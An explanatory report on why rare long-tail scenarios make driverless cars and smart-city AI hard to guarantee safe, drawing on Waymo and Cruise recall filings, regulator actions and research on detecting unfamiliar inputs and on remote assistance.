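# Long-tail scenarios in autonomous vehicles and smart-city AI: why rare cases make trustworthy behaviour hard to guarantee

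## What is a long-tail scenario?

A long-tail scenario is a rare situation that belongs to a very large set of rare situations, which together occur often. The idea matters for any artificial intelligence used in city streets, especially driverless cars, but also self-adjusting traffic signals, cameras that raise alarms and models that forecast floods. Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. A human driver might look for a moment but would drive on. A car's software may have had no training image of a person holding a disco ball, and its engineers cannot easily predict how it will classify such an image. They could add disco balls to the training data, but other unusual cases would remain, such as someone wheeling a wardrobe along on a bicycle.

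The name comes from a graph. Rank every kind of situation from the commonest to the rarest and plot how often each one occurs. The curve starts high, with things like following another car or stopping at a red light, and falls away to the right. If the tail is thin, the curve soon drops to practically nothing, and everything beyond that point adds up to very little. A patient team could list the leftovers and deal with them. A heavy tail drops to a low level and then keeps going through thousands upon thousands of kinds, each contributing almost nothing, and their sum is still large. (Statisticians separate "heavy" from "long" tails; people who write about driverless cars mostly use the words interchangeably.)

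Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, illustrated the contrast with numbers. If a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, there might be 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once in 100 million miles, or 100,000 kinds, each arising once in 100 billion miles. The overall rate is the same, but in a billion miles of testing, engineers would meet each of the 100 kinds about ten times and only about 1% of the 100,000 kinds. Koopman's next slide describes the real world as a heavy-tailed distribution, followed by a question mark, and how heavy the tail is does have to be measured. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could prevent engineers from making a car safe by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving on.

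For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched about 6.4 million miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. They kept about 0.03% as long-tail driving, or roughly one mile in 3,300. At that rate, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles, and a fleet that drives a million miles would cover about 300. Software picked out candidate scenes by set criteria, and human reviewers then rejected 70% of them, so a team with different criteria would get a different percentage.

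### Rare, difficult and dangerous

"Long-tail" is often used to mean rare, difficult for the software, and dangerous all at once. These properties overlap, but in their paper on *SAIL*, a method for predicting how road users will move, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out that a situation can be rare and trivial to predict, or common and extremely hazardous. They also complain that the literature has no consistent definition of the tail.

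A rare sight may not affect how a car should drive. Waymo (2026) used its simulator to generate a scene with a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, but if the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car can carry on as normal. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving clips, accounts for this in its scoring. A general-purpose AI model rates each clip from 1 to 10 for its value as a long-tail example. Clips with a noteworthy condition that makes no difference to the car's driving score 3 or 4, while the highest scores are for extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision or a highly atypical hazard.

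Heavy rain makes driving difficult but is not rare. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) classes rain, fog and darkness as common but hard-to-drive conditions, because they degrade camera images, and keeps long-tail events separate. A person stepping onto a marked crossing in broad daylight is neither rare nor difficult to handle, but can be killed if the car fails to stop.

Rao and colleagues turn the distinction into three scores for each recorded movement. The first is how far a prediction model's forecast was from the true path. The second is collision risk, which they calculate from the time left before two road users would hit each other. The third is the complexity of the movement, meaning how abruptly the vehicle accelerates and turns. The top 5% on each score came from different kinds of scene, so a team that searched for hard cases with only one score would miss some that the other scores would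 identify. The prediction score also depends on the model used, because a scene that one model predicts badly may be easy for another.

"Rare" can mean rare in the world or rare in the data a system learned from, so a claim that a situation is rare needs to specify which. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset that counts night driving as long-tail because about 88% of the scenes in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, come from daytime. *RoboTron-Sim* treats night driving as common. Both are right, because night driving happens every day in every city but is scarce in the data.

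### Four kinds of rarity, and the work zone

*Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga et al., 2026), a method for turning dashcam video into driving simulations, sorts rare driving situations along four axes: objects, road layouts, behaviour and conditions. Rare objects include debris, animals and the car-sized tumbleweed in Waymo's simulator. A road layout can be rare because a crew has closed a lane for the day or the weather has washed out the lane markings. Rare behaviour includes driving on the wrong side of the road, but also manoeuvres that are correct even though they break the letter of the traffic code. The rarity of conditions such as snow, fog, rain and glare depends on the place. For example, Waymo simulated light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, which would be very unusual in San Francisco, though light snow is common in Oslo.

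Unusual conditions, layouts and objects tend to occur together. In another of Waymo's simulated scenes, standing flood water covers a suburban cul-de-sac, hiding its layout and setting furniture afloat.

Work zones do this every weekday. Ghosh and colleagues describe cones, barrels, arrow boards and temporary signs that no designer would think to list, such as one saying that a Burger King was closed during construction. The lane closures contradict the car's stored map. Flaggers hold paddles that read "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other, workers shovel in live traffic, and police officers wave vehicles through. Sometimes the car should cross a double yellow line. A work zone in rain or at dusk involves all four kinds of rarity.

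*ROADWork Dataset* (2024) calls work zones rare and heterogeneous, while Ghosh and colleagues say that they occur frequently in routine driving. Both descriptions can be true because drivers pass work zones all the time but rarely pass the same one twice, and local rules for laying them out differ. Work zones therefore form a heavy tail, in which each case is rare but the cases together are common. They are dangerous for human drivers too. In 2023, 898 people died in American construction and maintenance zones, according to the federal count that Ghosh and colleagues cite. The large general-purpose models available in 2024 did poorly at recognising work zones, and commercial driverless cars were still having trouble with such zones in 2026.

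### What the systems do

In what Xu and colleagues describe as the traditional design, a driverless car repeats three steps many times a second. It perceives, turning the output of cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a description of the road and the things on it. It predicts where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Then it plans a path and a speed. Much recent research instead uses one "end-to-end" model that goes straight from sensor data to driving actions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixture of the two, in which one large model handles all the steps and a separate layer on the vehicle checks each proposed path.

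A rare event can cause trouble at any step. One scene in Xu and colleagues' dataset shows a falling scooter. The software has to detect the scooter at an unusual angle, estimate where it will slide, and brake or swerve in a way it should normally avoid for the passengers' comfort. Even perfect perception is sometimes not enough. In Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the sensible choice is to turn round.

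Other city systems have simpler outputs. Adaptive signal control measures queues at a junction and lengthens or shortens the green phases. Camera alert software scans video for, say, a person lying on a station platform and notifies an operator. A flood forecasting model uses rainfall and river levels to estimate how high the water will rise. Rare situations interrupt the normal work of a car or a traffic signal, but they are what alarms and flood forecasts are designed for. *Importance of Small Probability Events in Big Data* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about smart-city monitoring in general: in anomaly detection and security, a few rare events provide most of the information needed. The mathematical measures it surveys give an event more weight the less probable it is. That suits an intrusion alarm, but on a street these measures would rank the dinosaur costume above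 the person on the crossing, so severity has to be included in the calculation separately.

### Edge cases, design limits and unfamiliar inputs

An edge case is a single unusual situation in the long tail that a system may handle badly.

The first is legal as well as technical. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules of the state agency that licenses driverless cars, defines an automated driving system as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Its operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the maker designed it, such as certain types of road, times of day or weather. A company can exclude snow from the domain and keep its cars in the depot when it snows. If conditions change during a trip, the car should reach a "minimal risk condition", which in the California rules means a stable stop. But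 a company cannot exclude disco balls or wrong-way drivers in this way, because it cannot tell in advance when a car will meet them.

The other term, out-of-distribution input, means an input unlike the data on which engineers trained the model. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* illustrates it with a system that has data from dry roads and wet roads. A damp road falls in the gap between them, and a frozen or flooded road lies far outside both. A dry road slick with spilled oil is among the ordinary conditions the data should represent, and is missing only because it is so uncommon. An input can be out-of-distribution even when it lies well inside the declared operational design domain, as with a work zone that looks like nothing in the training data.

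Often no single element of a long-tail scenario is new. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists familiar objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as a standing pedestrian who is travelling at 20 miles per hour. Context can also change what a familiar scene requires. Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but when a person has a hand on a stop sign's pole, the right response depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If it is, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

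Koopman would count anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the street, and adds that any mistake without an equipment fault is an edge case by definition. Under this definition, no one can excuse an embarrassing failure as "just" a rare event. But a definition that covers every failure after the fact cannot be used to predict which failures will occur.

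### A good average and a guarantee

Waymo's 2025 account reports more than 100 million miles without a human driver and a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. That reduction is an average across all the situations the cars met. If p is the share of driving that a given kind of situation makes up, and r is the chance of harm when the car meets it, then the average risk is the sum of p times r over all kinds, so the common ones dominate. A guarantee about each kind of situation would instead require r to stay below some limit for every kind in a defined set, however small its p.

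A car can have an excellent average record without being guaranteed to behave safely in rare situations. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles and the car gets it wrong every time, it would make about ten errors over 100 million miles. Most of them would perhaps be harmless, and the overall record would hardly change. Training can also favour average performance over rare cases. Rao and colleagues note that prediction models trained to reduce their average error improve mostly on common, simple movements, to the detriment of rare ones. Koopman compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A sample of a million Powerball tickets would probably contain no grand prize, so anybody who learned the game from that sample would miss its most important outcome.

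The average is still a useful measure, because it reflects injuries avoided, and human drivers come with no guarantee for each kind of situation either. But it depends on the mix of situations in which it was measured. If the fleet moves to a city with harder winters or more roadworks, that mix changes and so does the average, even if the software stays the same. The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Koopman (2024) asks whether an uneven distribution of risk is acceptable, and notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents on the San Francisco Fire Department's list took place in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Without the number of miles driven there, we can't tell whether its streets were riskier, but a citywide average would not reveal it if they were.

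### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy if it behaves acceptably in rare situations as well as common ones, whereas trust is something people give or withhold. Capotescu and Eyal, who run the Trust Collaboratory at Columbia University, criticise engineers for treating trust as a by-product of trustworthiness, as if a lower error rate were bound to win the public over. They argue that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. They compare a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, which would delight its designers, with a spouse who is faithful 99% of the time, which nobody would accept. If an AI-controlled traffic light led to a pedestrian's death, they argue, hardly anyone in the city would be convinced by hearing that it still errs less than a human crossing guard. Their argument comes from social theory, and they do not measure how far trust falls or for how long.

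People can also trust a robotaxi more than their evidence supports. Someone who has taken fifty smooth five-mile rides has good reason to feel at ease. But at the rate in Waymo's logs, those 250 miles would have included less than a tenth of a mile of long-tail driving.

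## How do driverless cars fail in rare cases, and why do some failures return after a fix?

The most detailed public accounts of rare failures come from recall notices. A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety, and explain how it will fix it. For driverless cars, the fix is usually new software. Waymo regards such a recall as notice that it intends to fix the software, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*, and the cars can stay on the road.

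Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls involving school buses, flooded roads, freeway work zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. Human drivers learn about all of these situations before their driving test, but none of them comes up on an average trip.

The filings are Waymo's own account. Only Waymo has the cars' logs, but it also has an interest in how the failures are described. The filings are also brief. In those on school buses, floods and work zones, the "Description of the cause" box is empty, so any explanation has to come from the description of the defect and the timeline.

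### School buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus) out. In the cases that led to the recall, Waymo's cars stopped or were stopping, but then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. To do this, the software has to estimate why a bus has stopped, since it could be waiting for the robotaxi to clear the lane or picking up children.

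On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend, and by mid-September most of the fleet had it. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to that bus or to another priority vehicle. The old rule then applied, and the car drove on. Waymo reports that this behaviour appeared only with the August release, although the rule existed before it.

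Software engineers call this kind of fault a regression, where a change breaks something that used to work. This one would have been hard to find by testing the parts separately, because it came from the combination of the priority rule and the predictor. A test of the rule might show that cars moved aside when they were in the way, and a test of the predictor might show better forecasts on average. This account is an inference from the filing, in which Waymo does not describe its tests or explain why it changed the predictor.

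The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault was on September 22, 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the arm had folded back. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, close to children who were getting off. News coverage of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

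The two events of September 22 may be the same one, but the recall filing does not name a city. Whether they are the same matters because Waymo gave a different explanation for Atlanta. According to The Autopian, the company told Reuters that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. A car that can't detect the signals needs a different repair from one that detects them and then applies the wrong rule.

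Waymo's engineers found the priority fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and cars received it between November 5 and November 17. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. On December 2, a more senior board decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo filed the recall on December 10. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault, the last from November 14, and no collisions.

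By then the school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on all 519 of its buses, was already disputing that the problem was over. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on November 5 that updates were in place, but the district's lawyer counted five more violations by November 20. Some of those may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, since the rollout took until November 17. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-run hours, and Waymo refused.

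The later cases are harder to explain by a slow rollout. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, which brought the total for the school year to 24. The January 12 violation had a different cause from the recalled defect. The car stopped and requested help, and a remote assistant wrongly replied that the bus's signals were not active.

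Waymo's 24 violations were few compared with the more than 7,000 that the district's police had issued to all drivers. But Travis Pickford, the assistant chief, said that about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not get a second. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, whose fleet drives far more than any one person. Still, a ticket changes the behaviour of one human driver, while a software correction should change every car that Waymo runs, so repeat violations indicate that the correction did not cover the case.

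In November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents took place after November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents.

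The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while the period after it lasted almost a year. If there had been 12 incidents in the two months before and 18 in the nine or so school months after, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen from six to two. The query does show, however, that cars continued to pass school buses after an update that was meant to stop them.

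Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. But a citation needs a witness, usually a camera on the bus. Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases were only a small part of the problem, because many districts have no such cameras. Schools were also closed for part of the period. Still, Austin's cameras had recorded two dozen violations in a few months, so if they were still running, a long stretch without any violations would be real evidence of improvement there.

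### Freeway work zones

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. The following April, six of them drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Highway crews had planned these closures and put signs on the ramps. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs and drove past them. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures.

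On May 18, seven cars near San Francisco entered freeway lanes where crews were at work. This time the cars were already on the freeway, rather than entering by a closed ramp, and they drove between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding some other freeway hazard, or both. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards. One might have been a slow lorry ahead, with a coned-off lane beside it that looked like free space, but that is a guess.

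A couple told CBS News about riding in a robotaxi through a San Francisco construction zone that month (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Elliot Slade saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, then felt the car speed up. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo stopped freeway trips again on May 19 and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software improved recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, a useful precaution because it does not require a definite detection. Outside the software, Waymo improved its information on planned closures and gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. Cars began receiving the update on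 June 16, and freeway trips resumed on June 25.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in the city, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police slow or hold back all the lanes behind them, for example so that someone can clear debris ahead. To a driver unaware of this, the patrol cars might look like slow traffic with a gap beside it.

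California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where construction workers were present. It noted that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May. Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and suspended its freeway service in other states too.

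On November 19 Waymo filed two further recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes. The first, numbered 26E086, affected 4,488 vehicles, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's account of the filings. The closed-lane filing lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, none with a collision or injury. Waymo had no software remedy at the time and was keeping its cars off freeways until it did, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

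The description of the defect had also widened, from construction zones in the June recall to closed lanes in November's. Crews or police can close a lane for a crash, a spill or a fallen tree as well as for roadworks. Waymo may have decided that its earlier category was too narrow, although it has not said so.

The 13 entries that Waymo described in the June recall happened on only three days, and the three cars on November 5 all entered the same closure. Unlike human drivers, these robotaxis share the same software, so if one misreads a line of cones, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. A single closure can therefore produce several failures before anyone at the company notices, and each puts the same road workers at risk. The totals are also hard to interpret, because seven entries in one day could be seven separate problems or, as seems more likely, the same problem seven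 times.

### An officer out of sight

The other recall of November 19 followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies reported this from filing 26E087. Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on November 6.

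A person in the same position would remember the instruction to stop when a lorry blocked their view of the officer, because it would still apply for the next minute or so. The software likely inferred the instruction afresh from each view of the scene, so the instruction lapsed when the officer disappeared from view. Neither Waymo's public statement nor the published account of the filing gives this explanation.

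In both the school bus and the officer cases, the car correctly stopped but started moving again too soon. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it stopped.

### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down and drove in, and the flood swept it away.

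In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on higher-speed roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting floodwater. Slowing down makes many hazards less dangerous. At 15 mph, a puddle is less likely to make a car skid, and a pothole does less damage. But moving water can carry away a slow car as easily as a fast one, so the danger of a flood depends mainly on whether the car enters it.

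Slowing down without stopping is not enough here, as a simple calculation shows. Let q be the probability that the water is too deep, L the loss if the car drives into deep water, and s the loss from a needless stop. If slowing down makes little difference to L, the car should stop whenever q × L is greater than s. For example, if losing the car, perhaps with passengers inside, is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop at any q above 0.1%. The 1,000 is only illustrative, but with any large ratio the car should stop even when the water is probably shallow. Slowing down helps if the car uses the extra time to look again and can still stop before the water's edge.

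On a fast road, s is larger because another vehicle might hit a stopped car from behind. The filing gives no reason why the defect showed up on higher-speed roads, but engineers may have made the software less likely to stop there because of this risk.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and first used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This remedy narrowed the cars' operational design domain without changing the driving software. The final remedy was still in development on May 11, the date of the acknowledgement letter from the regulator, NHTSA (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

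Such restrictions can start the same day, as these did, and they don't depend on the car making a better decision, but they do require someone to know where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. That suggests the April restrictions missed some floods, perhaps on slower streets, which the restrictions were not designed to cover.

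### Cruise, and whether the pattern is wider than Waymo

An older crash involved several unlikely events in quick succession. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, and dragged the person about 20 feet. The pedestrian suffered serious injuries. Nineteen months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 automated vehicles after minor crashes* (2025) still cited the crash as a reason for the close scrutiny of driverless cars.

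In its recall notice that November, Cruise said the software had classified the crash as a side impact and so commanded the car to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the doors, because a car stopped in a live lane can cause another crash, but moving the car can seriously injure a person underneath it.

A test team could easily have had one scenario in which a pedestrian steps out and another in which the car pulls over after a light collision. The crash required both, along with another driver's collision just before and a person where the car's sensors had a poor view. A list of 100 single events gives 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so there are soon too many combinations for a team to write down. Most are harmless or absurd, but it is hard to know in advance which are both dangerous and realistic.

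The crash also resembles Waymo's trouble with school buses. In both, the software followed a reasonable rule about not blocking traffic when the car should have stayed still. The two companies use separate software, so the similarity is some evidence that the problem comes from the task itself, though the comparison is an inference from only two cases.

More recent evidence from other operators is thin. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. Until the regulator reports a cause, the case can't count for or against a common pattern. Waymo also appears most often in the record partly because it dominates the business. A company with a small fleet meets fewer school buses, and one that stays off freeways will have no freeway failures. A company may therefore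 have few recalls only because its cars have not driven much.

### Four kinds of cause

The failures have four kinds of cause, and a single failure can have several. The software can fail to detect something or put it in the wrong category. Reasonable rules can conflict, and the software can follow the wrong one. An update can break behaviour that used to work. A fix can cover the cases engineers have seen but miss similar ones.

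In the table, "stated" means the company gave the cause, and "inferred" means the cause is an interpretation of the events that no company or regulator has confirmed.

| Failure | Failed recognition | Conflicting rules | Side effect of an update | Fix too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | | Stated | Stated | |
| School buses, after the November 2025 fix | | | | Inferred |
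| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Stated | | | |
| San Francisco area lane closures, May 2026 | Stated as possible | Stated as possible | | Inferred |
| US 101 closure, November 2026 | | | | Inferred |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Inferred | | | Inferred |
| San Antonio flood, April 2026 | | Inferred | | |
| Officer's hand signal, May 2026 | Inferred | | | |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | Stated | Inferred | | |

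Earlier Waymo recalls mostly involved simpler situations. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* lists one from February 2024, issued because the software had wrongly predicted how a towed vehicle would move. Another came after a car hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix, and a third, in May 2025, followed 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles. NHTSA said that several of the incidents it was investigating involved objects in plain view that a competent driver would have avoided.

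Conflicts between rules are more prominent in the recalls from December 2025 onwards. However, the recalls are too few to show that failures move from perception towards judgement as perception improves, and they reflect which failures a company or regulator considered serious enough to report. The Phoenix ramps also count against such a shift, because the cars there failed to recognise signs.

The "Fix too narrow" column has the weakest support because every entry in it is inferred. The best-supported entry is the traffic break. Waymo's June update improved the car's response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on an open stretch of freeway with no cones, where the improvement would not have applied. However, Waymo has not explained the car's behaviour on November 6, and the software may have contained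 other rules for police vehicles.

### Why the same failure comes back

People outside a company count failures by what they see. A school district sees a robotaxi pass a bus and records a violation. Engineers look for causes, and one kind of violation can have several. At least three causes are on record for the school bus violations: the priority rule, signals that were out of the car's view (if Waymo's account of Atlanta is right) and a mistaken answer from a remote assistant. Even if Waymo completely removed the first, the district would still see cars pass its buses. Waymo could then truthfully say it had fixed that cause while the district truthfully reported more violations.

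Work zones have the same difficulty on a larger scale. The Phoenix cars missed signs on ramps, and the cars near San Francisco drove between cones. Fixing either problem might not fix the other, or help at a closure marked only by a police car with its lights on. If the remaining cases are as varied as those in Koopman's heavy tail, each fix removes a real danger but only a small part of the total.

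A change in priorities can also overcorrect. Waymo now ranks construction zones higher against other freeway hazards. If it ranked them too high, a car might brake hard for a few stray cones on the hard shoulder, with fast traffic behind it. A car that never moved for a bus would sometimes trap the bus. Engineers have to find a setting that works in every situation where both rules apply, including those they haven't seen. No source reports that the recent corrections went too far, but that risk is a good reason to test the opposite case whenever a priority changes.

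Later updates can also bring a failure back, because engineers keep changing the program after they fix it. Teams usually guard against this with regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on every new version. This catches a returning failure only if a test for it exists. Before September 2025, Waymo may have had no test in which a car had to *remain* stopped for a school bus while its predictor changed its prediction of what the bus would do. Nobody has said whether an update contributed to the closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026.

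Growth in the number of trips also makes incident counts harder to interpret. Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week in May 2025, the Los Angeles Times reported, and by November 2026 the company put the figure at over half a million. With twice as many trips, a fault that had become half as frequent per trip would cause as many incidents as before. The number of incidents may matter more than the rate per trip to the parent of a child on a school bus or to a road worker, but engineers need the rate to tell whether a repair worked. To calculate it, they need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus or a closed lane, and the recall filings do not contain those figures.

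A quiet period after a repair can be easy to misread. Waymo's cars returned to the freeways on June 25, 2026, and the earliest incident reported from the November filing is dated October 1. During those 14 weeks, the repair may have appeared to be working. It may in fact have worked until something changed in the autumn, such as the software, the roadworks or the addition of Austin's freeways in September. Or the cars may have encountered few closures of the kind they still could not handle.

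## What happens when a vehicle needs help, or a whole city changes at once?

Engineers can't write a fix for a situation nobody has met yet, so a driverless car also needs a plan for when its software has no good answer. This plan, called the fallback, usually has five steps. First, the software detects something unfamiliar. The car then slows down to gain time to reassess. If the situation is still unclear, the car contacts remote assistance, staff who guide it from a distance but don't steer it. If no usable guidance arrives, the car seeks a minimal risk condition, typically a stop at the side of the road. Finally, if conditions have moved outside the operational design domain, the company withdraws the car until they improve.

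Some faults are so severe that a car's system can no longer reach a minimal risk condition. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, makers must also describe a "failure mitigation strategy" for such cases, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This strategy is a controlled stop, which may well end in a traffic lane.

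Getting help depends on the vehicle first detecting a problem. The Waymo cars that missed the closure signs in Phoenix presumably detected no problem that would have triggered a request for help.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One method measures how far an input lies from the training data. A model converts each camera image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar scenes get similar numbers. With a single feature x, the distance could be |x − μ| / σ, where μ is the feature's average over the training images and σ is its typical spread. If nearly all the training images have a distance below 3 and a new one has a distance of 10, the software flags it. This method might flag a frozen road but miss a work zone made up of ordinary cones, lorries and people, even though their arrangement changes what the car should do.

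Another method compares the predictions of several models trained for the same task, but from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Training pushes the models towards the same answer on familiar scenes but not on unfamiliar ones, where they tend to disagree. For example, one might predict that a sliding scooter will stop at the kerb, and another that it will cross the lane. The more they disagree, the less the car should rely on any of them. This method takes more computing power, and models that share a gap in their data can still agree on the same wrong answer.

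A model's own confidence is an unreliable guide to when a vehicle needs help, because the model can be confidently wrong. A typical classifier gives each category a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. If the only categories are "traffic light" and "street lamp", it has to classify a disco ball as one or the other. The probabilities also depend only on the gap between the scores. With scores of 2 and 0, the standard formula gives the first category 88%. If an odd input happens to push the first score up to 6, the figure rises to 99.8%. A high probability means that one known category fits much better than the other, though neither may fit at all.

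With any method, engineers have to choose a threshold, and any threshold allows both misses and false alarms. A hypothetical detector might check each mile once, miss 5% of unfamiliar miles and wrongly flag 1% of familiar ones. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in early 2026. If 0.03% of those miles were unfamiliar, the share that Xu and colleagues kept as long-tail driving, the detector would catch about 1,140 of them a week and miss about 60. It would also raise about 40,000 false alarms. A stricter threshold for flagging miles would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar miles.

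False alarms can be dangerous. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's overview, a self-check could wrongly flag a harmless rounding difference as an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

### Asking a person

Waymo's remote staff respond when a car requests help rather than watching continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). On February 17, 2026, about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 cars. Other companies give their staff more power. Tesla told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven American companies covered in the office's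 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, refused to disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on them.

The staff can also be wrong, as one of the school bus incidents in Austin showed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the extended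 stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car had stopped correctly and asked the right question. Markey's report treats the incident as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance also has a more general difficulty, because a car asks for help when its own evidence is inconclusive, which leaves it little ground for rejecting the reply. It can refuse an instruction to drive into a wall that its lidar detects, but a wrong answer to a question it couldn't settle by itself is much harder to catch.

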